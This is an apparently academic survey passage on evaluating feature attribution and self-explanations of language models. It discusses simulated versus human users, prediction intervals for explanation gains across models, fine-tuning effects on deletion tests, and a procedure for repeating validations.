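That second figure is weaker evidence than it might seem. Choosing people by their scores removes much of the variation a statistical test has to overcome and leaves about five people per condition. The researchers had also favoured test questions on which the simulated user succeeded with the supposedly best attribution and failed with the others. A fairer analysis would select participants by something measured before the test, such as the strategy they wrote down during training.

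People did better than the simulated user in one case, when the task was to detect whether a function had used a forbidden feature. Participants treated any nonzero score as a sign of use. The simulated user, a small decision tree, had learned a higher cut-off from its 10 examples, so it missed slight influences.

### Replaying a study and marking texts

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, had seven language models repeat an existing experiment by Celar and Byrne. The experiment compared causal explanations, which describe what led to an output, with counterfactual ones, which describe what would have changed it. Both are written explanations, not attributions. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted an app's output for new cases, and stated their confidence. The app judged either whether a driver was over the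 alcohol limit, a familiar subject, or whether an unknown chemical was safe.

The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, reproduced six of the original study's nine statistical conclusions. Qwen matched all the conclusions about prediction, but every model did worst on those about confidence. The models matched the study's numbers less well than its conclusions. Qwen's comparisons between conditions came out the same way as people's, but its prediction accuracy differed noticeably from theirs, especially for the chemicals.

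Six out of nine is hard to interpret without a baseline, since a model that gave the same responses in every condition would also match any finding of no difference. The statistical test's assumptions held only partly for GPT-4o Mini, and the original study may have been in the models' training data. Results also depended on the set-up. Letting a model remember its earlier answers tended to improve the match, and so did averaging several runs into one simulated participant, which helped in 11 of 14 settings. Without human results for comparison, a researcher would not know which set-up to trust.

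*Beyond Proxy Metrics* adds that this replay covers only one study and does not address ranking several candidate explanations, which practitioners need to do to choose between them.

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) report higher agreement on a different kind of task. They studied models' free-text explanations of their own news summaries and medical suggestions. For example, an explanation might state that a summary should include the key event and any important quotations. Human annotators and GPT-4 Turbo both checked whether a new article contained each of these items, and whether the model's summary of that article did too.

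| Average kappa | News summaries | Medical suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Between two people | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Between a person and GPT-4 Turbo | 0.61 | 0.65 |

For news, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with one another. There were only three annotators per task, and this result depends on one pair of people whose kappa was 0.35.

The annotators could see the model's new output, so they did not have to predict anything. Checking whether a text mentions an event is a reading task with a fairly definite answer, and high agreement between human and machine annotators shows that a language model can do much of this annotation. It is not evidence that the language model would learn from an explanation as a person does, so it is a poor reason to trust a simulated user that has to make predictions.

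### Screening before a human study

Simulated users are most useful when there are many attribution methods to compare and people can test only a few. Suppose a researcher has ten methods and expects the good ones to raise accuracy from about 61 to 71 per cent. Testing all ten against a control takes about 350 independent judgments per condition, or 3,850 in total. If the researcher first uses a simulated user to select two methods, the human study needs 1,050 judgments.

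Screening can also improve the study's design. Chen and colleagues' agents could barely detect the missing-age error from SHAP scores when they saw one record at a time (63.2 per cent), but succeeded every time with 1,000 records. The researchers therefore showed their human participants 1,000 records in summary plots. If they had shown only a few records, they would probably have found no benefit, even if participants had read them carefully.

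A screen only needs to rank methods correctly when they differ greatly, and the tabular studies roughly support using simulated users for this. No study has yet shown that simulated users can do this for text attributions of language models. *ALMANACS* could not show it because no method helped overall, so there was no useful one for GPT-4 to identify.

Screening with simulated users can discard a method that would have helped people, and nobody finds out because the method is never tested with people. Researchers can check for this by including at least one low-ranked method in the human study. If it does as well as the top-ranked methods, the screen is not working for that task.

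### Why simulated users should not replace people

Like Chen and colleagues and Nofshin and colleagues, Mills and colleagues intend their simulation to "supplement, but not to replace" human predictors.

The practical objection to simulated users is that their answers depend on choices with no clear human counterpart. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), a paper about simulated participants in general, lists several such choices, including the prompt's wording, the order of the options, the response format and any persona given to the model. It also argues that claims about people require evidence that simulated answers correspond to human ones. That evidence has to come from people, so a researcher with a new task or a new kind of explanation needs a new human study.

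Some outcomes are also hard to simulate. The language models in the replay had the most trouble with confidence, the outcome that free-text explanations affected most among Hong and Roth's participants. People also misread scores, give up, or find strategies that others miss, and these behaviors are part of how an explanation works in practice. A designer needs to know if only half of users can learn to use a display, but a simulated user that applies one strategy throughout can't show this.

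People are an imperfect standard too. Ten participants per condition give noisy results, and labellers, unlike GPT-4, get tired. These are good reasons to run larger human studies, and to use simulation to measure how much usable information an explanation contains. They don't justify replacing people with simulated users when testing whether people can use that information.

### Interpreting a null result

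If a simulated user has almost no room to improve, like GPT-4 on hiring decisions, its null result provides almost no evidence about the attributions. If there is room to improve and a positive control succeeds, a null result should move the method down the list of candidates. It does not establish that the method is useless to people, because they might benefit from an explanation of something that a language model can infer from examples.

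A null result from people is direct evidence about usefulness, but it only counts against gains larger than those in its interval. Hong and Roth's data make a gain of more than about 7 points unlikely for their participants and questions, but they cannot show that the explanations had no effect. To claim that any benefit is negligible, a researcher should decide beforehand the largest gain that would count as negligible, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fall below it. At this level of accuracy, narrowing the interval to plus or minus 2 points takes about 4,600 independent judgments per condition.

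If an explanation helps the simulated user but not people, researchers should first check whether both did the same task, with the same background text and the same obligation to answer. If they did, the explanation may contain information that people cannot extract, and a simpler display or more time might help them. If the explanation helps people but not the simulated user, the human result should take precedence, provided the study is large enough and a second sample of people confirms it.

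## Testing whether a result holds for a newly analysed model

Researchers have usually validated an attribution method on models other than the new one a developer wants to explain. To decide whether to show attributions at all, the developer needs only the sign of the simulation gain to hold for the new model. Choosing between methods also requires their ranking to hold, and weighing the benefit against the drawbacks requires the size of the gain to hold.

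In Hong and Roth's tests with a simulated user, attribution formats ranked in the same order for Llama, Mistral and Qwen, with the top sentence giving the largest gain and the top word the smallest. The size of the gain was less consistent, ranging from 9.9 to 16.9 points for the top sentence. The gain from the top word changed sign between models, but each of these figures has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the difference in sign may be due to chance.

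The ranking was stable partly because the formats differed so much. It was less stable when Hong and Roth varied only the number of quoted sentences. Quoting a second sentence raised the gain for Mistral from 9.9 to 14.7 points but lowered it for Llama from 16.9 to 15.4 and for Qwen from 14.7 to 12.5. The two decreases could be noise, but the increase is probably real.

Any of these results may not hold for a new model. If its architecture is different, its gradients or attention weights may reflect what drives the output more or less accurately. Fine-tuning, meaning further training for a particular purpose, may have changed which words it relies on. It may have already learned the facts in a document during training, so that removing them from the document doesn't change its output. It may also respond differently to text with missing words, which affects both attributions based on deletion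 and the tests of them.

### Predicting the gain for a fourth model

The three gains from the top sentence (16.9, 9.9 and 14.7 points) have a mean of 13.8 and a standard deviation of 3.6. A prediction interval gives a range for the gain on one further model:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of models tested, s is the standard deviation of their gains, and t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three models and a 95 per cent interval, t is 4.30, so the result is

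13.8 ± 4.30 × 3.6 × 1.155 = 13.8 ± 17.9,

or about −4 to +32 points. The confidence interval for the mean is narrower, at about 5 to 23 points, but it describes the average over many such models, and the developer has only one.

Under the same assumptions, the chance of a zero or negative gain is about 4 per cent. The gain is therefore fairly likely to be positive for a newly analysed model, but it could be almost any size from negligible to twice the average.

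The calculation treats the new model and the other three as random draws from one population, and assumes that gains in this population follow a normal distribution. Three values are too few to check whether the distribution is normal. Treating the new model as part of the same population is reasonable for another open model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but not for a much larger model or one that reasons at length before answering. The dataset, the attribution method and the simulated user must also stay the same.

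Testing more questions would hardly narrow the interval, which would run from about −3 to +30 even with unlimited questions. Hong and Roth's counts of improved and worsened predictions imply a standard error of only 1.4 to 1.5 points for each gain, so most of the spread comes from differences between the models.

Testing more models would help much more. The table shows the interval if the mean and standard deviation stayed the same.

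| Models tested | 95% prediction interval for the next model (points) |
|---|---|
| 3 | −4 to +32 |
| 4 | +1 to +27 |
| 5 | +3 to +25 |
| 10 | +5 to +22 |
| 20 | +6 to +22 |
| Unlimited | +7 to +21 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few extra models. After that, the interval stays wide because the models really do differ.

Three models can also give similar results by chance. When the explanation quoted three sentences, the gains were 17.7, 16.4 and 16.4 points, and the same formula gives a much narrower interval of +13 to +20. But these gains are closer together than we would expect from sampling error alone, so the formula probably understates the uncertainty. A standard deviation estimated from three values is very unreliable. For the single-sentence gains, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.9 to 23 points.

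### Easy topics for one model, hard topics for another

Two models can have similar average errors across topics but very different errors on individual topics. In *ALMANACS*, Mills and colleagues found that hiring decisions were the easiest topic on which to predict Flan-Alpaca, with errors of 0.02 to 0.03 depending on the explanation, but the second hardest for Vicuna, with errors of 0.09 to 0.13. Without explanations, sycophancy was the hardest topic for Flan-Alpaca (0.19) and the easiest for Vicuna (0.04). Across all 12 topics, the rank correlation between the two models' errors without explanations is about −0.1, so a topic's difficulty for one model did not predict its difficulty for the other. Some of this may come from the questions, since the benchmark has a separate dataset for each model.

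The effect of attributions on individual topics did not carry over between the two models either. On eight topics, Integrated Gradients changed the rounded error for both models, but in the same direction on only two of them. Most of these changes were 0.01 or 0.02, so they are better described as noise than as real effects that reversed.

Attributions did not help GPT-4 predict Flan-Alpaca's hiring decisions, but it had almost no room to improve there. It did have room to improve with Vicuna, and attributions still did not help. Its error was 0.10 without explanations, 0.10 with attention and 0.12 with Integrated Gradients. The human labellers predicted only Flan-Alpaca, so it is unknown whether the apparent benefit to people on this topic would also appear with Vicuna.

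### Model family and model size

In *ReAGent*, Zhao and Shan (2024) compared eight attribution methods on six text-generation models, three from the GPT family and three from the OPT family. Their own method, also called ReAGent, repeatedly replaces a random share of the words with plausible substitutes from another language model and records how the probability of the original next word changes. They evaluated all the methods with a soft deletion test.

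The table shows part of the results, averaged over three tasks. Each figure is the logarithm of the ratio between a method's score and the score for random attributions, so zero means the method did no better than random.

| Method | OPT 350M | OPT 1.3B | OPT 6.7B | GPT-2 354M | GPT-2 1.5B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.2 | −1.4 | −1.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
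| Attention, all layers | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| ReAGent | 2.2 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 3.9 |

For LIME and Integrated Gradients, model family mattered far more than model size. Both methods did much better than random on every GPT model, but LIME did worse than random on the two larger OPT models. Size had no consistent effect. ReAGent's score rose with size among the OPT models, but rose and then fell among the GPT models. The largest OPT model was a community version with further training, so the effect of its size can't be separated from the effect of fine-tuning.

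A prediction interval can fail when the new model is not comparable to the models used to calculate it. For LIME, the 95 per cent interval for a fourth model's score, based on the three GPT models alone, would be −1.1 to 6.3, but two of the three OPT models score below that range. Six models from two families therefore provide less information about a third family than six unrelated models would.

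ReAGent came first on all six models in this test, although Integrated Gradients narrowly beat it on GPT-J in the companion sufficiency test. Zhao and Shan conclude that their method is more consistently faithful than the others. That may be true, but ReAGent's lead needs to be confirmed with a test that corrects for the bias Huang and Chan found in soft deletion tests.

### When the model already knows the answer

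Attribution can also change when a model learns something new. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) studied methods that score passages of a supplied document. The researchers assembled 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three passages came from a collection on which they then fine-tuned the models, and three from a collection they held back. When the models answered without any passages, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2 to 76.6 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 53.8 to 96.8 per cent for a Qwen3 model of the same size.

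Each method ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning, and the two rankings were compared using a measure of overlap that gives most weight to the top of the list. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical. The four methods scored between 0.34 and 0.56 on three models. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.3, so the least stable methods' rankings overlapped little more than chance.

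Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should give a supporting passage the same importance whether or not the model has already learned its content. The usual standard is whether the score reflects the passage's influence on the output. By that standard, a score near zero is correct if a fine-tuned model gives the same answer without the passage. Fine-tuning probably also changed many of the answers, and a different answer can have a different attribution. Low overlap between the base and fine-tuned models' attributions therefore shows that an attribution validated on the base model may not describe the fine-tuned one, but it does not show that either attribution is wrong.

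People may misread a low score. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly says that a certain command works in an old version of a programming library. The supplied documentation supports this answer, but its score is low because the model may already know the fact. A reader who takes a low score to mean "irrelevant" could discard the evidence needed to check the answer. The reader also can't rely on the scores to tell whether the model already knew what a passage says. When Trinh and colleagues adapted the four methods to label each passage as already learned or new, the labels were right only about half the time, about the same as guessing.

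The ranking of methods also changed with the model and the measure. For TyDiQA questions, the first three columns of figures below show how much the answer's log probability drops when the top-ranked part of the context is removed. For the cybersecurity questions, the last three columns combine the share of the context's benefit that the top three passages provide on their own with the share lost when those passages are removed. Higher is better in all six columns.

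| Method | Drop, Llama 8B | Drop, Qwen 8B | Drop, Qwen 32B | Top three, Llama 8B | Top three, Qwen 8B | Top three, Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64.2 | 61.7 | 40.9 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| AttriBoT | 38.9 | 99.8 | 41.1 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 17.3 | 50.2 | 19.6 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| TokenShapley | 11.2 | 49.8 | 6.5 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The clear winner of the deletion test was ContextCite on Llama but AttriBoT on the smaller Qwen model. TracLLM did poorly in the deletion test but selected the most useful passages for both Qwen models. TokenShapley's passages were by far the least useful for Llama but the second most useful for both Qwen models.

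The smaller differences in the last three columns deserve little weight. For Llama, the underlying shares for every method except TokenShapley are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that they were calculated from few questions or from heavily rounded accuracies. Trinh and colleagues also point out that the deletion test is partly circular for AttriBoT.

### How fine-tuning changes the response to missing words

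Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared two versions of Gemma, an open model with 2 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned one to classify texts, while the other was a general instruction-following version. They removed or masked the highest-scoring words in film-review sentences and counted a changed sentence as unusual if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99 per cent of the original sentences.

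| Change to the text | Fine-tuned version, unusual (%) | General version, unusual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 0.3 to 2.3 | 20 to 81 |
| Words replaced by a mask symbol | 0.0 to 0.5 | 93 to 99 |
| Words rewritten by another language model | 0.4 to 2.0 | 1 to 11 |

The ranges cover three attribution methods and, in the last row, three rewriting models. For the general version, a deletion or masking test may therefore measure how the model responds to strange text as much as how important the words are.

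Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh interpret the low figures for the fine-tuned version as resilience to damaged text. But the check relies on the model's own probabilities, and fine-tuning may have made these a poor guide to whether a sentence is normal. If so, the fine-tuned version might treat damaged text differently from normal text without the check detecting it.

To avoid damaged text, the researchers had another model rewrite the highest-scoring words to change the classification. They increased the share of rewritten words in steps of 10 percentage points, up to 50 per cent, until the classification changed. A lower average share means that the attribution method ranked influential words higher. With one of the rewriting models, a simple gradient method needed 33.5 per cent of the words to be rewritten for the fine-tuned version, compared with 44.6 per cent when words were chosen at random.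 For the general version, the figures were 41.4 and 44.8 per cent, so the method's advantage over random choice was about 3 points instead of 11.

The best method sometimes also changed. On longer film reviews, gradient norms were best for the fine-tuned version and gradient × input for the general one. On news articles, no method consistently beat random words for the general version. These results come from 200 texts per dataset and one small model, but they are a good reason not to assume that an attribution method validated on a specialised classifier will work on a chatbot.

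### Why deletion scores are not comparable between models

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, show why a higher score on the same deletion test does not mean that attribution works better on one model than on another. They ranked words with Integrated Gradients and masked them one by one, starting with the most important, until the classification changed. Their score, fidelity, is 100 per cent minus the average share of words masked. If the classification never changes, the text scores zero.

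They compared BERT with RoBERTa, a closely related model, on Wikipedia comments that were either toxic or harmless.

| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Classification performance (macro F1, %) | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Fidelity (%) | 30.4 | 11.8 |
| Texts whose classification never changed (%) | 9 | 86 |

BERT and RoBERTa performed almost equally well as classifiers, but BERT's fidelity was more than twice as high. The difference comes from the texts whose classification never changed. About 91 per cent of the comments were harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. RoBERTa's unchanged classifications were therefore usually reasonable, but they counted as failures of the explanation.

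Leaving out the texts whose classification didn't change reverses the comparison. RoBERTa's score of 11.8 per cent comes entirely from the 14 per cent of texts whose classification changed, so fidelity on those texts averaged about 84 per cent. The same calculation for BERT gives about 33 per cent. The reversal shows that the raw score depends strongly on how each model reacts to masked text. It doesn't prove that the attributions were better for RoBERTa, because the two averages cover different texts.

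Crothers and colleagues also found that masking shifted the models' internal representations away from those of ordinary text. The size of the shift differed between BERT and RoBERTa. Both models were fine-tuned classifiers, so fine-tuning does not guarantee that a model represents masked text as it does ordinary text. Crothers and colleagues still consider deletion tests meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model. A researcher with several models should therefore compare each method with random attributions on the same model, then check whether the ranking of methods holds across models.

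### What these tests imply for users

Apart from the work with simulated users, all of this evidence is functional, so it is most clearly useful for ruling methods out. If LIME does no better than random on a new model, people are unlikely to learn from its highlights what influences that model's output, and a researcher can drop it before recruiting participants.

Functional evidence can't show that a method will help users, and a change in the functional ranking may not change which method helps them most. The advantage of sentences over single words may carry over to new models more reliably than the advantage of one algorithm over another, because it depends partly on how well a reader can use a single word. So far, the only evidence for this comes from three models in Hong and Roth's study, which used a language model as the reader.

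No published experiment seems to have tested people with the same attribution method on several comparable language models, so there is no equivalent for human users of the interval of −4 to +32. With a simulated user, a large gain on the new model can be checked directly using relatively few questions. If the new model resembles the first three, explanations will change about 27 per cent of the predictions from wrong to right or from right to wrong. About 100 pairs of questions would then be enough to detect a gain of 14 points, while detecting a gain of 5 points would take about 840.

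## Repeating the validation when models change

When a new generation of models comes out, researchers will usually want to update the simulated user as well as the analysed model, and some of the old test items will have become too easy. A prediction interval calculated from older models may therefore no longer apply.

Suppose an old classifier made 250 errors on 5,000 labelled texts and its successor makes 50. A balanced test of the successor has far fewer errors to draw on, and a larger share of them will probably be ambiguous or mislabelled texts. Human participants who have got used to better models may also expect correct answers more often, and so predict differently even without an explanation.

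An old validation score is weak evidence about a new model. If a gain of 12 points in an old study becomes 5 points in a new one, the attributions may have become less useful, or the new simulated user may need less help.

### Replacing the simulated user

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested the same free-text explanations with two simulated users, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1. The explanations improved predictions by an average of 30 to 32 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 15 to 16 for GPT-4.1. The paper attributes the smaller gain to GPT-4.1 already predicting well without explanations, which left little room for improvement.

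The detailed results point instead to refusals, which counted as errors. The table averages the results for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations over the seven types of follow-up question. Each cell gives the percentage without explanations, then with them.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 52 → 85 | 64 → 81 |
| Correct, of those attempted | 84 → 87 | 84 → 86 |
| Correct, of all questions | 44 → 74 | 54 → 70 |

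Without explanations, GPT-4.1 still had 46 points of room to improve, but with them it scored lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two models were about equally accurate when they answered, so nearly all of the difference in gain comes from how often each one answered. A researcher who upgraded from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 would see the gain halve and might wrongly conclude that the explanations had become half as informative.

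Mayne and colleagues also tested self-explanations, using five simulated users, and room for improvement matters more in their study. The last column shows how often each user wrongly predicted that the analysed model would change its answer, first without explanations and then with them.

| Simulated user | Accuracy without explanations (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed (%) | False predictions of a change (%) |
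|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 11.9 | 34 | 39 → 20 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 10.9 | 33 | 35 → 18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 11.3 | 36 | 30 → 15 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 | 5.2 | 24 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 | 4.8 | 23 | 17 → 12 |

If explanations had removed a third of every user's errors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash would have gained about 7 points each, so their smaller room for improvement explains only part of the difference. The last column suggests another reason. Qwen3-32B often predicted that the answer would change when it didn't, and the explanations corrected this error. Gemini 3 Flash made the error less often even without explanations. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from correcting a fault in the simulated user, and the gain will shrink when a newer simulated user lacks that fault.

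This comparison also seems to mix two changes. The number of predictions behind each row suggests that the figures for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash cover only the three GPT-5 models, while the other rows cover all 18 analysed models. This probably doesn't matter here, because the published averages imply that Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 27B gained about 13 points on the GPT-5 models, still far more than 5.

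The order of the analysed models varied less across users than the size of the gain did. Mayne and colleagues report a concordance of 0.75 between the five users' rankings of the 18 models, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.69 between two users. Concordance rose to 0.95 when they averaged over groups of four users, but any two such groups share three members, so high agreement was almost guaranteed.

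Hong and Roth report the only comparable figures for attributions. They replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1 as the simulated user for the Llama explanations. The last column of the table shows how often the two users agreed on whether to answer the follow-up question or predict "NA", meaning the analysed model would decline.

| Explanation | Gain, GPT-5-mini | Gain, DeepSeek-R1 | Agreement on "NA" (%) |
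|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 3.9 | 40 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 3.9 | 44 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −0.1 | 43 |
| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 0.6 | 17 |
| Post-hoc rationale | 3.2 | 1.6 | 48 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 17.9 | 77 |

The broad pattern held, but the top sentence lost far more of its gain than the chain of thought did. The users' willingness to answer probably matters here too. Hong and Roth note that DeepSeek-R1 predicted "NA" much more often than GPT-5-mini for the fluent rewrites. The prompt includes an instruction to write "NA" if the question is unanswerable, and a cautious user has good reason to do so without the passage. Both users also had a limit of 512 tokens per reply. DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, so it may have reached the limit before making some predictions.

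Replacing the model that simulates the user can reverse the result. When Poché and colleagues tested concepts, attributions and written rationales, Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 showed similar patterns, with small gains that were clearest for concepts. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with all five kinds of explanation prompt, and significantly worse with four. Poché and colleagues note that Llama was the weakest of the four models and that one could dismiss its results as a failure of the simulated user. That may be right, but a researcher who drops a simulated user after seeing an unwelcome result can make almost any claim appear to hold. It would be safer to exclude simulated users beforehand, for instance if they fail a positive control with a synthetic model.

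### What survived in the ConSim replication

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also replicates ConSim, with several parts changed at once. Both studies ranked techniques for finding concepts, not feature attribution methods.

| | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed models | Several architectures, retrained for the study | One ready-made classifier per dataset |
| Main simulated user | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-3.5-9B |
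| Datasets | Four | Three of the same and one substitute |
| Predictions behind each score | 20 | 100 |
| Matrix factorisation | Non-negative | Semi-non-negative |

The replication first reconstructed the prompt from the original ConSim study. As in the original, sparse autoencoders, independent component analysis and matrix factorisation did better than no explanation, and principal component analysis and singular value decomposition came last. However, a sparse autoencoder ranked first instead of matrix factorisation. It stayed first with the revised prompt format and two more datasets.

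The division into better and worse techniques held up with new classifiers, a new simulated user and a new dataset, so it probably doesn't depend on any one of them. But these all changed at once, so nobody can tell from this comparison why a different technique came first. Poché and colleagues sensibly decline to interpret such differences, because the classifiers and the factorisation method had both changed.

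Repeating a validation can also reproduce a flaw in the original. Both studies included prompts with anonymised classes, so the ranking may have persisted partly because explanations could still score well by revealing the hidden labels. Repeating a validation therefore doesn't replace checking whether the original test measured the right thing.

### Separating the two causes

To find out why a gain has changed, a researcher can test both the old and new analysed models with both the old and new simulated users. Each cell in these invented results gives the percentage of correct predictions without attributions, the percentage with them, and the gain.

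| | Old simulated user | New simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Old analysed model | 60 → 72 (+12) | 74 → 81 (+7) |
| New analysed model | 62 → 72 (+10) | 76 → 81 (+5) |

Someone who compared only the old pair with the new pair would see the gain fall by 7 points, from 12 to 5, but could not tell how much of the fall came from each replacement. The other two cells show that replacing the simulated user lowers the gain by 5 points for either analysed model, and replacing the analysed model lowers it by 2 points with either simulated user.

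The normalised gain helps to interpret the other 5. For the old analysed model, attributions removed 30 per cent of the old user's errors and 27 per cent of the new user's, so most of the drop with the new user comes from its higher accuracy without attributions.

The two effects don't always add up so neatly. The interaction measures how far the effect of replacing the user depends on the analysed model:

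interaction = (gain for new model with new user − gain for new model with old user) − (gain for old model with new user − gain for old model with old user).

In the table, this is (5 − 10) − (7 − 12) = 0. If the new pair had shown no gain, the result would be (0 − 10) − (7 − 12) = −5. The new user would then have particular trouble with the new model's attributions, and the researcher would have to read individual predictions to find out why.

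An interaction combines four gains, so it is hard to measure precisely. With about 1,200 questions, as in Hong and Roth's study, each gain has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 2.8 points, so an interaction of −5 points would not be statistically significant. Using the same questions in all four cells may reduce the error, but a small study is unlikely to detect more than the two main effects.

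### A procedure for repeating the test

1. **Save the old study.** Keep the items, prompts, attributions, outputs and individual predictions, along with the exact model versions. A new simulated user can then predict the old model's saved outputs even after the provider has withdrawn that model. At least one simulated user should have downloadable weights, because the crossed design also needs the old user to predict the new model.

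2. **Keep a fixed set of items and add fresh ones.** The fixed set makes the comparison fair, and the fresh set guards against items that have become too easy or entered the training data. Mayne and colleagues found four explanations in which Gemini 3 Pro recognised that a question came from a well-known diabetes dataset. Four is very few among more than 145,000 explanations, but a model can also know a dataset without mentioning it. If the gain has changed only on the fixed items, familiarity with them is a likely cause.

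3. **Check the new simulated user before testing the attributions.** It should pass a positive control and should not rely on shortcuts. The researcher should also record how often it declines to answer, since the gains of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 differed mainly for that reason.

4. **Fill all four cells.** Each cell needs predictions with and without attributions, which makes eight sets. If the old pair's predictions are on file, six sets remain for the fixed items, or about 7,200 predictions for 1,200 questions. The attributions for the new model have to be new, but the method and display should stay the same.

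5. **Repeat part of the human study.** One group should predict the new model with attributions and another without them. A third group can predict the old model's saved outputs without attributions. If its accuracy differs from that of the original participants, either people's expectations or the kind of people taking part have changed.

6. **Decide beforehand what result would withdraw the earlier claim.** Suppose the claim is that attributions raise a simulated user's accuracy by at least 5 points. The researcher could withdraw it if the whole 95 per cent interval for the new pair lies below 5, and keep it if the whole interval lies above 5. With the standard error of 1.4 points, a gain of 1 point would withdraw the claim and a gain of 9 would support it. A gain of 6 would leave the question open until there are more data.

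If a claim is about people, a fall in the simulated user's gain should prompt a new human study but not settle the claim by itself, because Hong and Roth's human participants gained far less than GPT-4.1 did from the same kind of explanation.

### Evidence on recent models

Mayne and colleagues' study is a useful example of testing many models at once. It covers GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, all of which now have successors, as well as open models. The models chose between two answers to questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

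A more capable model did not necessarily give more useful explanations. Explanations removed 36.5 per cent of errors for a Gemma 3 model with only 4 billion parameters, 34.7 per cent for GPT-5.2, and 28.4 per cent for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Usefulness rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the closed models. A developer therefore can't assume that a new model's explanations will be at least as useful as its predecessor's.

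The choice of dataset mattered even more. On average, explanations reduced errors by 42.8 per cent on diabetes questions but only 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, they reduced errors by a third overall but increased them by 30 per cent on moral dilemmas. If a validation is repeated on just one of these datasets, its conclusion could depend heavily on which one is chosen.

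In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a self-driving car continue straight, killing four men, explaining that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulated users predict incorrectly after reading it, and this happened in 7.7 per cent of cases for GPT-5.2. That figure may overstate the harm, since it can include cases where the users would have been wrong without the explanation too.

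None of these results concerns feature attribution. The attribution studies from 2026 that used simulated users, such as Hong and Roth's, analysed much smaller models. Mayne and colleagues' results can't replace tests of attribution on larger models, because the results for the top sentence and the chain of thought changed so differently when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini.

### What closed weights and hidden reasoning rule out

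Researchers without access to a model's weights can't use Integrated Gradients or attention scores, but they can still use methods that delete parts of the input. If the service also withholds output probabilities, which Hong and Roth used for their attributions, researchers have to score each deletion by how similar the output text is before and after it.

Moving from an open model to a closed one can therefore force a change of attribution method, which adds a third cause to the two in the crossed design. Running the text-only method on the old model too would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the new model.

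Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a provider may show only a summary of it or nothing at all. The researcher then can't hold the reasoning fixed while deleting a sentence from the prompt. Every deletion leads to new reasoning, so the score combines the effect of the missing sentence with random variation between runs. Averaging over several runs reduces this noise but takes more queries. For a document of 20 sentences, deleting one at a time takes 21 queries, including one for the full document, or 210 with ten runs of each version.

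When a model hides its reasoning, researchers also can't attribute its answer to particular reasoning steps or compare the reasoning with the model's explanation. Mayne and colleagues could make that comparison only for the Qwen 3 models, which expose their full reasoning. The explanations helped simulated users more than the reasoning did, perhaps because the explanations were much shorter (135 words on average, compared with 722). It is unknown whether this also holds for models that hide their reasoning.

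A prediction experiment needs only inputs, outputs and something to show the user, so neither restriction prevents it. But a closed model limits which attributions researchers can test and how they can check whether those attributions are faithful.

### How much to repeat after a small update

Few developers would pay to repeat the full validation every time a provider adjusts a model. The original ConSim experiments cost about 7 dollars, but the replication used 590 hours on H100 graphics processors, or about 1,800 dollars at an assumed price of 3 dollars an hour. Human judgments add to the cost, because detecting a 10-point gain takes about 350 independent judgments in each of the procedure's three groups, or about 1,050 in total.

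Some changes seem to matter little, at least for self-explanations. Mayne and colleagues rewrote the opening of the prompt in three ways and found no significant effect on the normalised gain. Longer reasoning produced a slight improvement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no detectable trend for GPT-5.2.

Further training can change how useful a model's explanations are. Mayne and colleagues tested successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish intermediate stages of training. The explanations generally became more useful during the later stages, but became less useful when the developers trained one branch to answer without extended reasoning. A provider might describe such a change as a minor update, so the version number is a poor guide to whether the validation still holds.

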